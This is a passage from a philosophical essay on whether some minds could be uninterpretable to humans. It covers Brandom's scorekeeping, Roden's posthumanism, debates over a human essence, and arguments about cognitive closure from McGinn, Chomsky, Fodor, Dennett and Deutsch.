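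Lewis also came to think that we should interpret Karl as a member of his kind. If a certain hardware state stores a particular number in one model of pocket calculator, Lewis thinks we would still say that it stores that number in a defective calculator of the same model, where the state no longer does its usual job. Similarly, one of Karl's states might be the belief that he is a fool because the same state is that belief in others of his kind, even if nothing Karl does fits it. A single creature could therefore have thoughts that make no sense of its own behaviour, but this could not be true of a whole species, because Lewis requires such failures to be exceptional.

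### Brandom on borrowed thoughts

Brandom agrees with Dennett that we attribute beliefs in order to make sense of agents in terms of their reasons. But as Roden explains, Brandom thinks Dennett's account leads to a regress because it leaves the interpreter's own thoughts unexplained.

If a frog that snaps at flies has beliefs only because someone can usefully treat it as having them, then its beliefs get their content from that interpreter's thoughts. If the interpreter's thoughts get their content from another interpreter, and so on without end, then no one's thoughts have any content to pass on. Brandom concludes that some creatures must have *original intentionality*, meaning that their thoughts are about things without getting their content from an outside interpreter.

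Brandom finds *sapience*, the ability to give and assess reasons, in communities whose members hold one another to account. A parrot can learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as any person. But a person who says that something is red commits herself to its being coloured, and others can challenge her if she denies that it is. Brandom considers the parrot merely *sentient*, because it responds to differences in its surroundings but cannot give reasons for its responses.

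Members of such a community understand one another by keeping track of what each has committed herself to and what she is entitled to say. Brandom calls this *scorekeeping*. In Roden's example, you see a masked figure in a red costume climbing a skyscraper. You are entitled to say that Spiderman is climbing it, but you don't know that Spiderman is Peter Parker, so you are not entitled to say that Peter Parker is climbing it. Someone who does know keeps a different score, on which your remark has consequences for Peter Parker. Brandom thinks that a claim gets its content from these scores, and that there is no master score they must all match.

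Brandom's answer is more definite: the other members of a thinker's community must be able to interpret it. But he then has to explain how creatures without thoughts could have begun to keep score.

### The ticket-taker

Scorekeeping depends on *norms*, or standards of correctness. Brandom uses an argument from the philosopher Saul Kripke to show that a norm can't just be a regularity in what people do. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers all fit the rule for addition, but they also fit a rule called "quus", which gives the sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. For 60 and 70, addition gives 130 and quus gives 5, and nothing in her past answers determines which is correct.

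Appealing to what she is *disposed* to answer doesn't satisfy Brandom either. She may be disposed to forget to carry the one, and that disposition would be a disposition to make mistakes, not a different rule. (Roden notes a reply by the philosophers C. B. Martin and John Heil, who say that she may really have the disposition to add while something else blocks it.)

Brandom proposes that norms exist because creatures treat one another's actions as correct or incorrect. A ticket-taker who lets in people with tickets and turns others away makes a ticket count as permission to enter. This can explain how thinking began only if the ticket-taker can do it without having any thoughts. Brandom therefore says that the treatment consists of reliable dispositions to respond differently to different things, such as a disposition to open a door for some people and not for others.

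Hattiangadi (2003), in *Making it Implicit*, argues that this does not solve the problem Brandom raised for others, and Roden reports that Dennett made a similar objection. Suppose the ticket-taker opens the door to a woman with a ticket. His action fits the rule that ticket-holders can come in, but it fits equally well with a rule that anyone can come in, or that only ticket-holders born within five miles can. It even fits a rule that nobody can come in, if he opened the door by mistake. More observation would exclude some of these rules but leave countless others, just as more sums would still leave rules like quus.

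If the ticket-taker *judges* that only ticket-holders may enter, that settles which rule he is applying, but his judgment already has a definite content, which is what Brandom was trying to explain. Punishment raises the same problem. If Emma, who has no language, kicks John for making the sound "that's red" at the wrong moment, her kick does not reveal which of many possible rules he has broken.

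Hattiangadi accepts that rules must be implicit in what speakers do, because a speaker who needed another stated rule to apply each rule could never begin, but she denies that Brandom has explained how rules can be implicit. *Implicit Norms* (Salis 2019) defends Brandom against her.

Roden considers two repairs to Brandom's account. Brandom could say that a practice has norms if an ideal interpreter would see norms in it, but then he would be relying on an unexplained interpreter, which is what he criticized Dennett for. Or he could adopt Joseph Heath's suggestion that norms arise when one creature acts expecting a certain response, another responds by approving or punishing, and the two settle into a stable pattern. This seems plausible for creatures that already have expectations. If they have none, it is hard to see how they differ from two pendulum clocks on the same beam, which can also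 synchronize.

Much of Brandom's account survives the objection as a description of people who already think and talk, but the objection weakens his claim to have explained where thinking comes from. That matters here because his account was supposed to supply the missing theory of the interpreter.

### Interpretable by what?

Roden concludes that interpretability in principle is "ill defined unless we have some conception of what is doing the interpreting". He objects that interpretationism explains minds in terms of a skill whose nature and limits nobody knows, so we cannot use it to work out in advance what minds there could be. He does not say that interpretationism is false.

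Whether a mind is interpretable may depend on the interpreter, much as whether a leaf is edible depends on the eater. Koalas thrive on eucalyptus leaves that would poison most other animals. We learn very little from calling a leaf "edible in principle" until we know whose digestion is meant, and if any possible digestion counts, it is hard to think of anything inedible.

"Ill defined" is a little too strong as a description of all four readings. We know roughly what it means for a human to interpret something, even if some cases are unclear. Roden's complaint is much more damaging when the interpreter can be any possible creature, or an ideal one. But an interpretationist needs one of those readings if it is implausible that every mind must be interpretable by humans.

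*Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* sets out the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki's reply on Dennett's behalf. Developmental psychologists study a real, naturally occurring kind of interpreter, and we can say that a creature has beliefs if its behaviour has the sort of pattern these interpreters pick out. The interpreters are thinkers too, because their own behaviour has the same sort of pattern, which others like them can pick out. Zawidzki sees no vicious circle in this, since in the end there are only patterns of behaviour and dispositions.

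This may well answer Brandom's regress, because no mind has to get its thoughts from another's interpretation. But it identifies the interpreters as those psychologists have found, who are humans. Using that as a test for every possible mind brings back the problem of anthropocentrism. If Zawidzki allows other kinds of interpreter, Roden can ask again which ones.

### What humans can infer about all agents

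Roden thinks many philosophers assume, without having shown it, that posthumans would have to think and act as humans do in the ways that matter most. He calls this *anthropologically bounded posthumanism*, and sets out the argument for it roughly as follows:

1. There are certain conditions that all agents meet.
2. Any agent that knows it is an agent can correctly infer that all agents meet those conditions.
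3. Humans know that they are agents.
4. So humans can correctly infer that all agents meet the conditions.
5. Posthumans, if there were any, would be agents.
6. So humans can correctly infer that posthumans would meet the conditions.

Brandom holds that an agent in the full sense must belong to a community whose members give and ask for reasons. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, also cites Daryl Wennemann, who holds that an agent must be a person, able to reflect on itself as a member of a community bound by shared norms. If so, posthumans might be robots with very odd habits, but they would still be social and would probably use language.

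The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is doubtful. I can know that I am alive without knowing what life requires. Someone who knew only animals might infer that every living thing needs oxygen, but many bacteria live without it. Roden makes a similar point about experience. Time seems to flow continuously, but we cannot tell whether it really does by attending to it, just as we cannot remember very fine differences between colours. He thinks our practice of interpreting one another is equally "dark" to us, in that being able to do it teaches us little about how it works or how different other minds might be.

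He therefore prefers *anthropologically unbounded posthumanism*, which leaves us to learn from experience what posthuman agents are like. They might be talkative and sociable, or we might be unable to describe them without first making one or becoming one.

Rejecting the argument for bounds doesn't show that there are none. The first step could be true even if nobody could establish it by reflection, and perhaps all possible agents do answer to reasons. Roden has shown that we have no guarantee of this, so nobody can rule out radical aliens in advance, but his argument doesn't give us a reason to think they are possible.

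Roden's position also becomes harder to state the further he takes it. He first used a modest idea of an agent as a system that maintains itself and can use its surroundings to survive. A bacterium does that without being especially baffling. By 2018 he doubted that even self-maintenance was necessary, because he could imagine an agent that kept no part of its structure fixed. He then faced a dilemma. If some agents are unrecognisable as agents, we seem to be calling things agents that meet none of our tests for being one. If an agent must be recognisable as one, there are no unrecognisable agents. He thinks the second option fails too, because it reduces agents to whatever our practices lead us to call agents. That may be so, but it doesn't rescue the first option. Someone who says there could be wholly unrecognisable agents still has to explain what makes them agents.

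### Must a serious intelligence answer to reasons?

The contemporary philosophers Ray Brassier and Reza Negarestani defend a version of the bounded view without assuming anything about human nature. According to Roden, they deny that humans have a fixed essence and hold that being human means being able to revise, through argument, what being human is. But they still think any serious intelligence must be a "subject of discourse", able to measure what it does against public standards.

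There is a good case that serious thinking requires the ability to question one's own standards. Imagine a machine that designs aircraft, tests them and scraps the ones that crash. Its designs improve every year, but it is only filtering them. To count as thinking seriously about flight, it should also be able to ask whether a test was fair and reject a design that passed for the wrong reason. A system that could never question its own standards would be stuck with the ones it started with. This seems to be a limit on any intelligence, whatever it is made of.

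But this argument supports a need for self-criticism, not for a public. An engineer working alone can discover that her wind tunnel gives false readings. A rationalist will reply that she learned the difference between a true reading and a false one from other people. No doubt she did, but to show that *every* intelligence must learn it from others, the rationalist needs to explain how a community creates standards that its members could not have had alone. Brandom's account was the leading candidate, but it has trouble with the case of the ticket-taker.

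Roden concludes more from the failure to explain how norms arose than it supports. He says that we have no reason to suppose that posthuman agents would have to be subjects of discourse. The failure removes one argument that they would have to be, but it does not show that anything could think without norms. Humans plainly answer to reasons, although nobody has a satisfactory explanation of how they came to, and all other thinkers may do so too.

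Even if the rationalists are right, their view would not rule out radical aliens. A community of aliens might give and ask for reasons among themselves, and answer to standards they share, while no human could follow the exchange. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* adapts an argument by the philosopher John Hawthorne that would give us a little common ground with them. According to the argument, anyone who cares whether it is raining thereby cares whether it is *true* that it is raining, so all agents have some interest in truth. That would be a place to start, but two people can both care about truth even if one cannot follow the other's proof.

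Brassier and Negarestani could answer that no exchange of reasons is permanently closed to humans, since humans can keep revising their concepts, and even themselves, without limit. That would exclude radical aliens, but only if no limit on understanding is essential to being human.

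## Does "uninterpretable to humans in principle" presuppose a human essence?

Roden argued in 2012 that no limit on understanding could be essential to being human, because humans have no essence. His argument could succeed even if Davidson and Dennett were wrong about interpretation.

### Roden's argument in steps

Roden calls a property essential to a kind if no member of the kind can lack it. If humans are essentially rational, for example, then nothing could be human without being rational. Speaking English is not essential to humans, because humans could have existed without English. A human cognitive essence would be a set of essential properties that concern thinking, and could include inabilities as well as abilities.

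His argument takes up only a few sentences of the essay. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. A radical alien is a being that humans necessarily cannot understand.
2. If humans necessarily cannot understand something, that inability belongs to a human cognitive essence.
3. There are no such essences.
4. So there are no facts about what humans necessarily cannot understand.
5. So the set of humanly uninterpretable things is not defined, and there are no grounds for holding that posthumans would belong to it.

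Roden had made a similar objection in *Deconstruction and Excision in Philosophical Posthumanism* (2010), where he compared the world after Vinge's Singularity to Kant's things in themselves, since both are supposed to lie beyond the limits of human thought. He argued that anyone who believes in such limits must think that human thought has a fixed form, and he denied that it has one.

The last step of the 2012 argument is odd. If the first three steps are true, nothing is a radical alien, so the set of things that humans necessarily cannot understand is empty. An empty set is well defined, like the set of even primes greater than two. Calling the set undefined would instead mean that there is no answer to what belongs to it. The claim that we have no grounds for expecting radical aliens is much weaker, since there might be some anyway. Roden needed only this weakest claim for his ethical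 purposes, because he wanted to stop people from treating posthumans as beyond evaluation before any had appeared.

He later became more cautious about essences too, writing in 2018 that if there is an essential human nature, "nobody knows what it is", and that it is best to manage without one. That is sensible, but it doesn't support the third step, because if nobody knows whether humans have a cognitive essence, nobody knows whether it makes anything closed to them.

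### Species without essences

Roden supports the third step by arguing that essences seem to play no role in the best scientific explanations of how living things, technologies and societies came to be as they are. Natural selection, for example, works on differences between individual organisms and does not shape them to fit a pre-existing form.

He combines this with the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's *flat ontology*, which holds that the world contains only individuals. They differ in size and lifespan, but none has a higher status than the others. On this view a tiger is an individual, and so is the tiger species, which is much larger and older and has tigers as its parts. The parts of an individual need not share any trait, just as the districts of a city need not share an essence that makes them parts of that city.

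The idea that species are individuals is also popular outside Roden's circle. Brigandt, in *Biological Species*, describes it as the dominant position since the 1970s, at least among biologists. Many philosophers of biology reach a similar conclusion by thinking about ancestry. If chance assembled an animal on a distant planet that matched a tiger gene for gene, most of them would deny that it was a tiger, because it had no tiger ancestors, whereas a tiger's cub with a drastic mutation would still be a tiger. *Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?* reports that a 1997 survey found at least 28 definitions of a species in the scientific literature. The main families of definitions all require the members of a species to belong to a single lineage, but differ on what separates one lineage from another.

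These considerations do not rule out essences everywhere. Chemists explain how gold behaves by the number of protons in its atoms, and many philosophers think that having atoms with 79 protons is what makes something gold. Treating species as individuals doesn't rule out essences for species either. We can still ask what makes an animal part of one species and not another, just as we can ask what made Gaul part of the Roman Empire, and the answer might be the animal's genes.

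In *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism* (2021), the philosopher Michael Devitt holds that the essence of a species is at least partly an underlying, mostly genetic property of its members. He thinks biologists need such essences for their explanations. If someone asks why an animal has a hump, it is informative to answer that it is an Arabian camel. Devitt says this answer can explain the hump only if being an Arabian camel is partly a matter of what the animal is like inside.

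Devitt also accuses his opponents of confusing two questions. One is what makes a group of organisms a species, rather than a subspecies or a genus. The other is what makes an organism a member of a particular species, such as the domestic dog. He thinks the biologists' definitions answer only the first, so they cannot show that genes play no part in the answer to the second. *Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?* accepts that the questions are different but argues that they are logically connected in ways that defeat the accusation.

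Roden's argument depends less on this dispute than it seems to. Suppose Devitt is right that some genetic property is essential to being human. On his view, a camel's essence helps explain its hump, but a camel whose hump is surgically removed is still a camel. An inability to follow some alien's thoughts would presumably be similar. It might result from human genes and still be something a human could lose. To derive an essential inability from Devitt's theory, someone would have to show that no upbringing, tools or surgery could enable a creature with the essential genes to understand the alien.

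If his opponents are right and only ancestry matters, then by Roden's definition there would be a human essence after all, since no human could lack the right ancestry. Talpsepp (2023) treats such historical essences as a rival to the usual genetic kind, and rejects both. But an essence that consisted only of ancestry would not help someone who believes in radical aliens. A lineage keeps the same ancestors however much its members change, so having human ancestors does not limit what anyone can understand.

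Roden can therefore drop the claim that there are no essences and make only the more easily defended claim that no account of what makes somebody human includes a permanent inability to understand.

### The angle nobody can trisect

The second step is that whatever humans necessarily cannot do belongs to a human essence. Geometry provides a counterexample. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no method using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts.

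The proof starts from a length of one unit. Each step with ruler and compass produces lengths that one could also calculate by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. Each new square root at most doubles the degree of the simplest equation, with whole numbers as coefficients, that the length satisfies. That degree must therefore be 1, 2, 4, 8 or some other power of two. To trisect an angle of 60 degrees, one would have to construct the cosine of 20 degrees, which is a solution of

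> 8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0

This equation has degree three and no solution that is a fraction or a whole number, so it can't be broken down into simpler equations of the same sort. Because three is not a power of two, no sequence of steps with ruler and compass can produce the length.

No human could possibly trisect that angle with those tools. But human nature does not explain this, because a Martian or a god with a ruler and compass would fail too. The explanation lies in the tools and the angle. (Archimedes knew a way to trisect any angle with a compass and a ruler that has two marks on it.)

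This creates a problem for Roden's definition of essence. If an essential property is one that no member of the kind can be without, then the inability to trisect the angle is essential to humans, and so is being identical to oneself. The second step becomes true by definition, but the third becomes false, because humans have some properties that they could not lack. Roden can't have meant to deny that, so by "essence" he must have meant something informative about what it is to be human.

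In 1994 the philosopher Kit Fine argued that a property can be necessary to a thing without being essential to it. Socrates cannot exist without belonging to the set whose only member is Socrates. But Fine denied that belonging to this set is part of what Socrates *is*, since you could know everything about his nature without having heard of sets. Socrates is also necessarily distinct from the Eiffel Tower, but nobody would mention the tower in explaining what he is.

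In Fine's sense of "essential", humans are not essentially unable to trisect the angle, so the second step is false. Roden's argument works only if the second and third steps are both true in the same sense of "essence", and it is hard to find such a sense.

Roden could reply that radical aliens differ from the angle because they are supposed to be closed to humans but might understand one another very well. If the Neptunians of the earlier example could understand an alien and humans necessarily could not, geometry or logic alone would not explain the difference, and something about being human would have to be part of the explanation. So he could narrow the second step to say that human nature must help to explain any necessary human inability that some other beings don't share.

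This is more plausible, and Fine would probably accept something like it, since he thought that every necessary truth holds because of the nature of some thing or things. But human nature might explain very little of the inability. Perhaps nobody can understand the alien without holding infinitely many thoughts in mind at once, and humans are by nature finite. The inability would then follow from human finitude and what understanding the alien requires, without itself being part of what it is to be human. To rule this out, Roden would have to deny that humans are essentially finite, and an argument about species does not obviously show that they aren't.

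### Three things "cannot" might mean

The claim that humans cannot understand an alien has three readings, which differ in strength. The differences are easiest to see in symbols. Let "Hx" mean that x is human, and let "Uxm" mean that x understands minds of type m. The definition refers to a type of mind because any particular alien might have been simpler than it is. "L" states the actual laws of nature, "Px" means that x has only the mental equipment that humans have now, and "□" means "in every possible situation", including those with different laws of nature.

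| Reading | In symbols | In words | Does it need a human essence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaphysical necessity | □∀x(Hx → ¬Uxm) | In no possible situation does any human understand a mind of type m | Yes, if other beings could understand it |
| Natural law | □(L → ∀x(Hx → ¬Uxm)) | In no situation that obeys the actual laws of nature does any human understand one | No |
| Humans as now equipped | □(L → ∀x((Hx ∧ Px) → ¬Uxm)) | In no situation that obeys those laws does a human with present equipment understand one | No |

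Each reading implies the one below it but not the one above it. Roden argues against the first reading, which is a very strong claim because it would be false if even one human understood the alien in a universe with different physics. Few people who worry about incomprehensible posthumans have any reason to assert that reading.

The second reading is more like saying that no human could survive on the surface of the sun. We can believe that without a theory of human essence, because we know how hot the sun is and what happens to bodies at that temperature. Similarly, understanding the alien might require a process that no living brain could survive and no device attached to a brain could supply. Both claims still depend on what we count as human. If engineers could replace a person's body with something that withstands the heat, and we still counted the result as human, the claim about the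 sun would be false.

The third reading avoids this difficulty because it specifies the equipment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly defined a posthuman capacity as one that greatly exceeds what any current human could attain without new technology. Roden quotes this definition and objects to its emphasis on improvement, but the definition doesn't presuppose a human essence. Richardson (2026) applies a related idea to language, arguing that human languages can represent anything that any language can, and proposing to call a language alien because of the cognitive resources needed to understand it.

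"Present equipment" is better understood as the sort of brain people are born with, plus any notation, instrument or teacher they can learn to use. If it included only today's notations and computer programs, a theorem that nobody can follow until someone invents better notation next year would be beyond humans as now equipped, even though that is an ordinary failure in practice. An alien that nobody could understand on the broader terms would be uninterpretable in principle, as people usually mean it.

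On this reading, the set of minds that humans cannot interpret has vague boundaries, but it is no less well defined than the set of weights that humans cannot lift. Roden himself concedes that unaltered humans might fail to interpret posthumans, which fits this reading.

### Common limits without a common essence

The third reading assumes that present-day humans have enough in common for a statement about their abilities to make sense. What they have in common need not be an essence, since several philosophers have explained how a species can have typical traits without one. In *Recent Work on Human Nature*, Kronfeldner, Roughley and Toepfer (2014) sort responses to Darwin into those that defend essences in the traditional sense, those that would drop the idea of human nature, and those that revise it.

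Richard Boyd's theory of *homeostatic property clusters* is one revision. On this theory, members of a species tend to share many traits because certain mechanisms, which in animals include inheritance, interbreeding and a common environment, keep producing those traits together. No single trait is required. A tiger that is born white or loses a leg still has most of the traits tigers usually have. Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a cluster an essence. Brigandt describes the theory as a revised notion of essence, while *Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?* treats it as a rival to Devitt's essentialism.

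Edouard Machery defines human nature as the traits that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Walking on two legs is part of human nature in this sense, even though some people never walk and are no less human for it. His account describes what is common among humans and leaves open what it takes to be one.

An inability can be typical in the same way. Almost no adult can see ultraviolet light, because the lens of the human eye absorbs most of it before it reaches the retina. People who have had a lens removed without an ultraviolet-blocking replacement can often see a little of it, usually as a whitish blue or violet. Evolution explains the general inability, but surgery can end it, and the patient remains human. If humans cannot understand certain minds, that might be a similar fact about human brains.

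Roden accepts much of this. In 2010 he allowed that humans might share forms of thinking that distinguish them from everything else, such as the ability to build complex thoughts out of sentence-like parts, and that these could be products of history. He later compared barriers to communication with barriers between species. Animals that cannot mate with one another end up in separate populations, and creatures that cannot exchange sentences might end up in separate societies, but neither separation requires an essence. But if a shared human ability can be a contingent product of history, so can a shared inability.

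The argument from essences also proves too much if it is meant to exclude limits of this kind. Biologists don't attribute an essence to rats either, so by the same reasoning the set of things rats cannot understand is undefined, and number theory is not closed to them in principle. This is true in the sense that lineages change. Rats and humans share an ancestor that lived tens of millions of years ago and presumably knew nothing about prime numbers, and some of its descendants are mathematicians. But what a lineage may become, given enough time and enough changes, gives us no reason to expect that a rat will follow a proof.

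### If people can be altered

Suppose surgeons give a woman called Nora an implant, and after some years of practice she can follow the thoughts of an alien that no one else could interpret. Her success shows that humans can interpret the alien only if she is still human.

If she is, then a human understands the alien, so it was never true that no human could. Roden argued along these lines in his 2011 abstract. He said that human thought already takes place in systems that include technology, and that connecting new devices to those systems could give people access to things that had been closed to them. He drew on Andy Clark, who calls humans "natural born cyborgs". Clark and Chalmers argued in 1998 that if we would count a process as thinking had it happened in the head, we should also count it when part of it happens on paper, as when someone uses written figures to keep track of a long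 calculation. Clark concluded that wiring people to machines would continue what humans have long done, and that no posthuman future awaits us. Roden inferred that the only necessary limits on human thought are those that natural law places on every physically possible cognitive technology.

This doesn't quite follow. The fact that people can extend their minds in many ways doesn't show that they can extend them in every way that physics permits for some mind. Roden offered a further reason for optimism in an essay the following year. If a technology could create posthumans, it might also create go-betweens who could think both in sentences and in whatever the posthumans used instead. That is possible, but building a new kind of mind from scratch is a different task from attaching one to an existing brain, and someone who could do the first might not be able to do the second.

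The go-betweens might also have trouble reporting back. Roden takes one possible posthuman medium from the computer scientist Brian MacLennan, who described systems of representation that vary continuously, so that even the smallest difference in an image can change its meaning. Sentences, by contrast, are made of separate words that a reader must be able to tell apart. Someone who could think in both media might understand a posthuman's image perfectly but find no sentence that fully expressed its meaning.

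Suppose we say that Nora is no longer human. It is still true that no human understands the alien, but perhaps only because we refuse to call anyone who understands it human. Similarly, no amateur can be paid to play tennis, but only because anyone who is paid counts as a professional, and any amateur could turn professional. If an essentialist included the inability to understand the alien in the human essence, anyone who came to understand it would stop being human, and the limit would hold whatever people learned to do.

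We might have a less trivial reason for saying that Nora had stopped being human. No caterpillar can fly, because wings come with many other changes that turn it into a butterfly, not because the word "caterpillar" means something flightless. Perhaps any change that let Nora understand the alien would also alter her so much in other ways that we would have independent grounds for not calling her human. The limit would then be a real discovery about humans. But the insect that was once a caterpillar does fly, and Nora does understand the alien. If she had wanted to know beforehand whether the alien would always be a mystery *to her*, the answer that no human can understand it would have been misleading.

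The main accounts of what makes someone human mostly agree that the implant alone would not make Nora nonhuman. Her ancestry and genes are unchanged. Devitt's *Individual Essentialism in Biology* (2018) discusses the doctrine that an organism belongs to its species essentially, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Biological Essentialism* reports that he accepts it. If he is right, Nora could not leave the human species without ceasing to exist. The bioethicist Nicholas Agar holds that posthumans would appear only when enhanced people became reproductively isolated from everyone else, and one operation would not cause that. Roden thinks it depends on whether she still functions as part of human society and its technology, a system he calls the *Wide Human*, which also includes pet pigs and toothbrushes. If Nora goes home to her family and her job, she is still part of it.

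So Nora probably stays human, and if an implant like hers is possible, the strong claim that no human could ever understand the alien is false. Whether such an implant is possible depends on facts about brains and aliens, not on a theory of essence.

Allowing any alteration would make the question too easy, however. Surgeons could replace a rat's brain with a mathematician's, but nobody would say that the rat had come to understand number theory. If Nora's implant replaced her mind with a copy of the alien's, someone would understand the alien, but it would be a stretch to call this human understanding. She needs to keep enough of her old way of thinking to compare the alien's thoughts with her own. That requirement is vague, and it could rule out alterations needed to understand a very strange mind. Some minds might then be closed to humans even with the best possible implants, because anyone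 altered enough to understand them could no longer understand humans.

### A limit on every interpreter

Roden granted that natural law might limit every possible cognitive technology. Such a limit would not depend on a human essence, because it would apply to Neptunians as much as to humans, just as the theorem about angles does. Somebody who believes in radically uninterpretable minds might therefore try to avoid his objection by claiming that no physically possible interpreter could make sense of certain minds.

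This leads to the interpretationist's objection that a creature nobody could interpret has no thoughts. One could avoid this objection by allowing the interpreter to be an ideal being not bound by the laws of nature, or by agreeing with Lewis that thoughts don't need an interpreter. But even without interpretationism, it is hard to believe that nobody could interpret the creature, because if it is physically possible, so is a twin that could presumably understand it.

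Roden has since described a possible exception. In *Reduction, Elimination and Radical Uninterpretability*, he imagines agents that can alter any part of themselves as finely as they like, and argues that on certain assumptions they could not use beliefs and desires to predict even their own future states. If so, their twins could not predict them that way either. But it would then be doubtful whether such agents had any beliefs to identify, and an interpretationist would say they had none.

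Neither objection rules out a limit that applies to humans as they are now equipped but not to some other interpreters. The aliens could understand one another, which should satisfy Davidson, and the limit would come from how human brains happen to have evolved, which Roden's argument allows. Roden could still point out that such a limit might be temporary, but it would be just as real for people who never had the operation or who lived before anyone could perform it.

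## Are there limits to human thought that would put some minds out of reach?

If the way our brains evolved prevents us from understanding some minds, there must be thoughts that no amount of teaching could help a human understand. Several philosophers and linguists expect that such thoughts exist, because human brains evolved as other animals' brains did, and every other animal seems to have limits of this kind.

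### Closure, boundedness and mysteries

McGinn gives the standard definition of cognitive closure, quoted in *The Brain and its Boundaries* (Dennett, 1991). A type of mind is *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if and only if its "concept-forming procedures" cannot extend to a grasp of the property or an understanding of the theory. Monkeys, for example, are closed to the property of being an electron. McGinn thinks humans are closed to whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. He doesn't regard that property as supernatural, and a different kind of mind might find it easy to understand.

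Ignorance counts as closure only when the obstacle lies in the thinker's mind. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, point out that nobody can observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe. This is not closure, because an extraterrestrial would face the same limit.

Fodor reached a similar conclusion by thinking about what any theory of the mind must say. He called a mind *epistemically bounded* if its organisation restricts what it can believe in ways that matter for knowledge. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out his argument in steps:

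1. Human minds have built-in structure.
2. A mind with built-in structure cannot form just any thought.
3. If a mind cannot form just any thought, some significant truths are unthinkable for it.
4. So some significant truths are unthinkable for humans.

Fodor defended the first step by asking what a mind without structure would be like. He gave the example of a brick, which is really unstructured and doesn't learn anything.

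Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which humans could solve, from *mysteries*, which they never could. How parents pass on their traits was a problem until biologists worked out the structure of DNA. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) adds that what counts as a mystery depends on the kind of organism. Ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that humans can match only with sophisticated instruments. If humans could not grasp the concepts some creature thinks with, its beliefs would be a mystery to humans but not to others of its kind.

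### From rats to humans

Chomsky's best-known example is a rat in a maze. Rats can learn complicated routes, but *Cognitive Capacity* describes a maze in which the rat must turn right at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). Even if a rat learned the first few turns by rote, it would not know what to do at the next branch, because it has no concept of a prime number. Chomsky says no amount of training would give it one.

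Rats and every other nonhuman species have some concepts they cannot acquire. Humans are a species too, so there are probably concepts that humans cannot acquire. Chomsky thinks this is a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that let humans grow arms and legs prevent them from growing wings, and he expects that the genes that let humans think also prevent them from acquiring some concepts. He also thinks people should be grateful for their limits, because an organism whose genes imposed no constraints would be a shapeless blob.

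The lack of any example of a concept that humans cannot acquire doesn't show that there are no such concepts. Rats can't give examples of the concepts they lack, and anyone who could explain such a concept to us would have shown that we can acquire it.

The argument is a respectable induction, but it is not as close to a truism as Chomsky suggests. Arms and wings compete for the same place on the body, but it isn't obvious that one concept would get in the way of another. Vlerick also rejects the third step of Fodor's argument, because a limit on *how* a mind represents things need not limit *which* things it can represent. He imagines one creature that locates a point in space by two coordinates, and another that divides space into smaller and smaller frames. The second creature may be unable to think in coordinates, but it can pick out the same point just as precisely.

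This is a good answer to Fodor and Chomsky, who were asking what humans can find out about the world, but it is less reassuring about other minds. To interpret a creature, we have to know how it represents things as well as which things it represents. Someone may believe that Spiderman is on the roof without believing that Peter Parker is. Vlerick grants that alien scientists might represent the world in ways that "could never be intelligible to the human mind". For him this is harmless, but it means that those scientists would be at least partly uninterpretable. We might still know what their theories were about, and perhaps whether they were right.

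The induction also doesn't show that any mind is closed to humans, even if some concepts are. Such a mind would have to possess those concepts and use them in most of its thinking. Rats cannot learn number theory, but a laboratory rat can still predict some of a mathematician's behavior, such as when she is about to feed it.

### Questions that monkeys cannot ask

Dennett doubted the induction from other animals' cognitive limits to our own because he thought humans can understand questions that other animals cannot. A monkey cannot understand what an electron is, but it cannot wonder what one is either. "The monkey isn't baffled, not even a little bit," he wrote. Humans, by contrast, can ask how the brain produces consciousness. Dennett therefore demanded an example of a creature that definitely understands a question but definitely cannot understand the answer.

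In *The Role of Language in Intelligence* (1994), Dennett called the argument from other species "pseudo-biological" because it ignores language. Through language, each human brain benefits from the work of all the others. People now easily understand ideas that were unthinkable for the geniuses of their grandparents' generation, which no other animal can do. Dennett concluded that the burden of proof lies with those who think some things are beyond human understanding.

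Dennett also appealed to the unlimited number of sentences that humans can understand. Demircioglu (2016), in *On an Argument from Analogy for the Possibility of Human Cognitive Closure*, quotes a version that uses the Library of Babel, an imaginary library containing every possible book. One of its books must be the best account of free will in under 500 pages of short English sentences. If we can understand every sentence in that book, Dennett asked, couldn't we understand the book?

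The best account under 500 pages might still be a poor one, and a reader can understand every sentence of a book and still miss the argument, as the chess-playing child did with the four-move checkmate. She also comes close to meeting Dennett's demand, since she fully understands the question of how White can win but cannot take in the answer. She will probably grow out of this, but a person who stayed at her mental age for life would not.

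Demircioglu argues that a lack of language explains only some of the limits on what animals can understand. Dennett himself wrote that a chimpanzee may readily grasp things that a dog cannot. Neither animal has a language, so the chimpanzee must have some other advantage, and there may be creatures with the same sort of advantage over humans.

In *Interrogative Closure*, McGinn suggests that questions, too, can be closed to a mind. An animal might wonder what the sun is without being able to ask what explains its movements. If there are questions that humans can't ask, we won't be baffled by them, just as monkeys aren't baffled by electrons.

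Demircioglu grants that humans can ask about any property, because asking about a property requires little knowledge of it. Someone can ask "What is the property that physicists call spacetime?" while knowing almost nothing about spacetime. Similarly, anyone could point at an alien and ask what it was thinking, but they might not be able to understand the answer.

Dennett is right that language weakens the comparison with rats, because it lets people build on two thousand years of other people's mathematics. But he accepted that humans might never understand some things. He criticized McGinn for declaring consciousness to be one of them without looking properly at the science.

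### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that human thought could have such limits. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people are *universal explainers*, able to explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch argues that if human brains lack speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If brains lack something that no machine could make up for, Deutsch thinks Rees's claim amounts to saying that the world is inexplicable, and that this is no better than appealing to the supernatural.

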